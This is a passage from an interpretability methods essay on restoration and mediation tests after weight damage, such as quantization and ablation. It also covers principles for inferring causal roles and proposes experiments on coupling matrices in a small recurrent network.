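Restoring weights at an important site doesn't always recover much performance. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) examines models whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Activation patching had pointed to the first and last MLP blocks as the place where the models compute. Keeping these two blocks at higher precision recovered 55.5% of the lost performance in Mistral-7B, but at most 13% in six of the nine models. Patching may still have found the right blocks, because if lower precision does little damage to an important block, restoring its precision cannot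 help much.

### Why a perfect score can mean little

The output always passes the restoration test, because restoring it returns the loss to its original value whatever damage we did and however the network works. A coordinate just before the output passes almost as easily, because it already contains the result of the earlier computation. In a feedforward network, the full activity of any layer downstream of all the damage also passes.

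In Qwen3-32B, replacing the activity at the last position after layer 54 of 64 corrected 80.7% of 187 failures. Hu, Wang and colleagues warn that this does not show the earlier layers naturally make the same correction. We learn more from restoring a few coordinates soon after the damage than from restoring a whole vector near the end. Any control coordinate should come from the same place.

The opposite problem arises for coordinates upstream of the damage, because only coordinates that the damage has altered can get a nonzero share in this test. If we delete a1 and a2 in the sign network, h1 and h2 keep their usual values. Restoring them changes nothing, so their restored share is 0, although they carry x. Restoring the sum inside the sign function gives a share of 1.

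A high share does not show that a coordinate is unique either. If one coordinate determines another, which then determines the output, both can score 1. Two parallel coordinates can also each score 1 if either alone is enough to determine the output.

The score can be perfect for a coordinate that plays no part in ordinary runs. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, the activity is (x, 0, x) and the readout weights are (0, 2, 1). Cutting the input to h1 and h3 makes all the activity 0. Restoring the projection onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 then changes the activity to (x/2, x/2, 0). The output is again x, so the restored share is 1, but the output comes entirely through the dormant unit h2.

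We can make the test stricter by also inserting the intact network's value from a *different* input. If the coordinate carries the answer, the damaged network should give the other input's answer. If the coordinate only keeps the network working, as g does, the original answer should return. This control does not expose the dormant route, so we should also check which units supply the output.

### The test as causal mediation analysis

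Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) traces the idea of this indirect effect to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and by Pearl in 2001. Interpretability researchers usually treat a change of input as the cause, but in the restoration test the cause is the damage to the weights and the mediator is the coordinate.

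Write L(w, z) for the loss when the network has weights w and the coordinate has the value it would take under weights z. Each can be clean (c) or damaged (d). The total effect of the damage splits into two parts:

L(d, d) − L(c, c) = [L(d, d) − L(d, c)] + [L(d, c) − L(c, c)].

The first bracket is the indirect effect, which disappears when we restore the coordinate, and the second is the direct effect, which remains. In the invented example, the total effect of 0.80 is an indirect effect of 0.70 plus a direct effect of 0.10. The restored share is the indirect effect divided by the total. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), mediation analysis is a special case of testing whether a simpler causal model describes a network. Here the simpler model is a chain of three variables.

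The formula also suggests a reverse experiment, which puts the damaged value into the intact network and measures L(c, d) − L(c, c). The two experiments can give completely different results. Suppose the damage spoils two coordinates, A and B, and the loss is 0 when the network works and 1 when it fails.

| How the network uses A and B | Share restored by repairing A alone | Share of the harm caused by spoiling A alone |
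|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 |
| It needs both | 0 | 1 |

We therefore learn more from running both experiments than from either score alone. Comparing single coordinates with groups also helps. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) makes this comparison for gender bias in GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, changing a selected 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and many of the others reduced the effect. Individual coordinates' shares of the total effect need not add up to 1.

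### Relevance, role and organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms, plus a preliminary one about measurement. It compares neuroscience with interpretability and argues that both fields have often mistaken one kind of evidence for another. Its principles match the series fairly closely.

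| Principle | Matching experiments |
|---|---|
| 0. What we find depends on how we measure it | fair controls, several measures of damage |
| 1. The choice of neurons, directions or circuits is itself a hypothesis | overlap measurements, tests in other coordinates |
| 2. A network may represent information that it does not use | value swaps |
| 3. Causal relevance differs from causal role | swaps with predicted results, selective impairment |
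| 4. Causal roles differ from organisation | joint ablation, restoration |
| 5. Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the choice in principle 1 | repeating the series across networks and tasks |

A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the organisation is how the roles depend on one another. In the sign network, deleting g shows that it is relevant. Setting it to 0.5 halves every output and setting it to −1 reverses every output, which suggests that its role is to scale the result. It acts after the network has added h1 and h2, which is part of the organisation. We could know that g, h1 and h2 are all relevant without knowing their roles or how those roles depend on one another.

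To establish a role, Hu, Jiang and colleagues recommend predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which later quantities should change or stay the same. To establish the organisation, they recommend perturbing particular inputs or paths and measuring the intermediate quantities that should depend on them. The restoration test applies this second approach to one path, from weights through a coordinate to the output.

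They do not prescribe a fixed order, and a single study need not cover every principle. Their advice on principle 2 is a little too permissive because they accept removing information as well as changing it. Removal can have no effect even when the network uses the information, as with h2 in the sign network.

Principle 5 matters because an algorithm can stay the same while the components that implement it change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite circuits whose components changed during training while their algorithms stayed fairly consistent. A claim about one coordinate in one network may therefore fail in another, even if the broader description of the algorithm still holds.

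### What the series would test in T_CC

Dräger found that deleting the T_CC couplings did not harm the dense copying network, while deleting T_C→R harmed it greatly. T_CC has far fewer entries, so it would be worth checking whether size explains the difference before looking for a mechanism. A fair control would delete many random pieces of T_C→R, each with the same total size as T_CC. If most of these deletions were also harmless, the asymmetry would mainly reflect how much of the matrix each deletion removed.

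If the asymmetry survived this control, we would need to distinguish three explanations. T_CC could be unused, meaning that almost no activity passes through it. It could be redundant, with another route supplying the same information. Or it could change the hidden activity only in directions that never affect the readout.

| Experiment | Unused | Redundant | Outside the readout's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
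| Measure the activity passing through T_CC | almost none | substantial | substantial |
| Delete T_CC and measure the change in hidden activity | almost none | may be substantial | substantial, but the readout ignores it throughout the run |
| Delete T_CC along with another route | no added harm | added harm if it is the backup | no added harm |
| Swap in T_CC's contribution from another sequence | almost nothing changes | output may change, and matches the donor's if we also swap the backup | hidden activity changes but output does not |
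| Restore T_CC's contribution after a harmful joint deletion | no recovery | recovery | no recovery |

Measuring the activity would be easy because the complement has only eight dimensions in this network. We would record activity along them during ordinary runs and multiply it by the entries of T_CC. This would separate "unused" from the other two explanations, and we could then use joint deletions to look for a backup.

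Dräger's joint deletions are reasonable evidence that T_CC and T_RR do not back each other up, but weaker evidence about T_C→R, the direct route from the complement to the leading patterns. With that route deleted, T_CC may have had no way to help even if it normally does. Dräger also did not delete the diagonal blocks of T, through which each pattern sustains itself, so those blocks could contain a backup.

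The restoration test cannot start from the T_CC deletion in the copy task. Accuracy is 1.00 before and after the deletion, so there is no loss to restore and the restored share would be 0/0. The context-dependent integration task is better suited to the test because deleting T_CC there severely harmed performance. Dräger suggests that the couplings within the complement help sustain the running total of the evidence.

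We can test this suggestion by running the damaged network for 48 steps and, halfway through, setting the coordinate for the running total to its value in the intact network. If the suggestion is right, the output should be correct immediately afterwards and then drift, because the damaged weights still can't sustain the total. If we instead inserted the total from another trial, the output should start from that trial's total. If T_CC only kept the network in working order, the output should return to the original trial's total in both cases.
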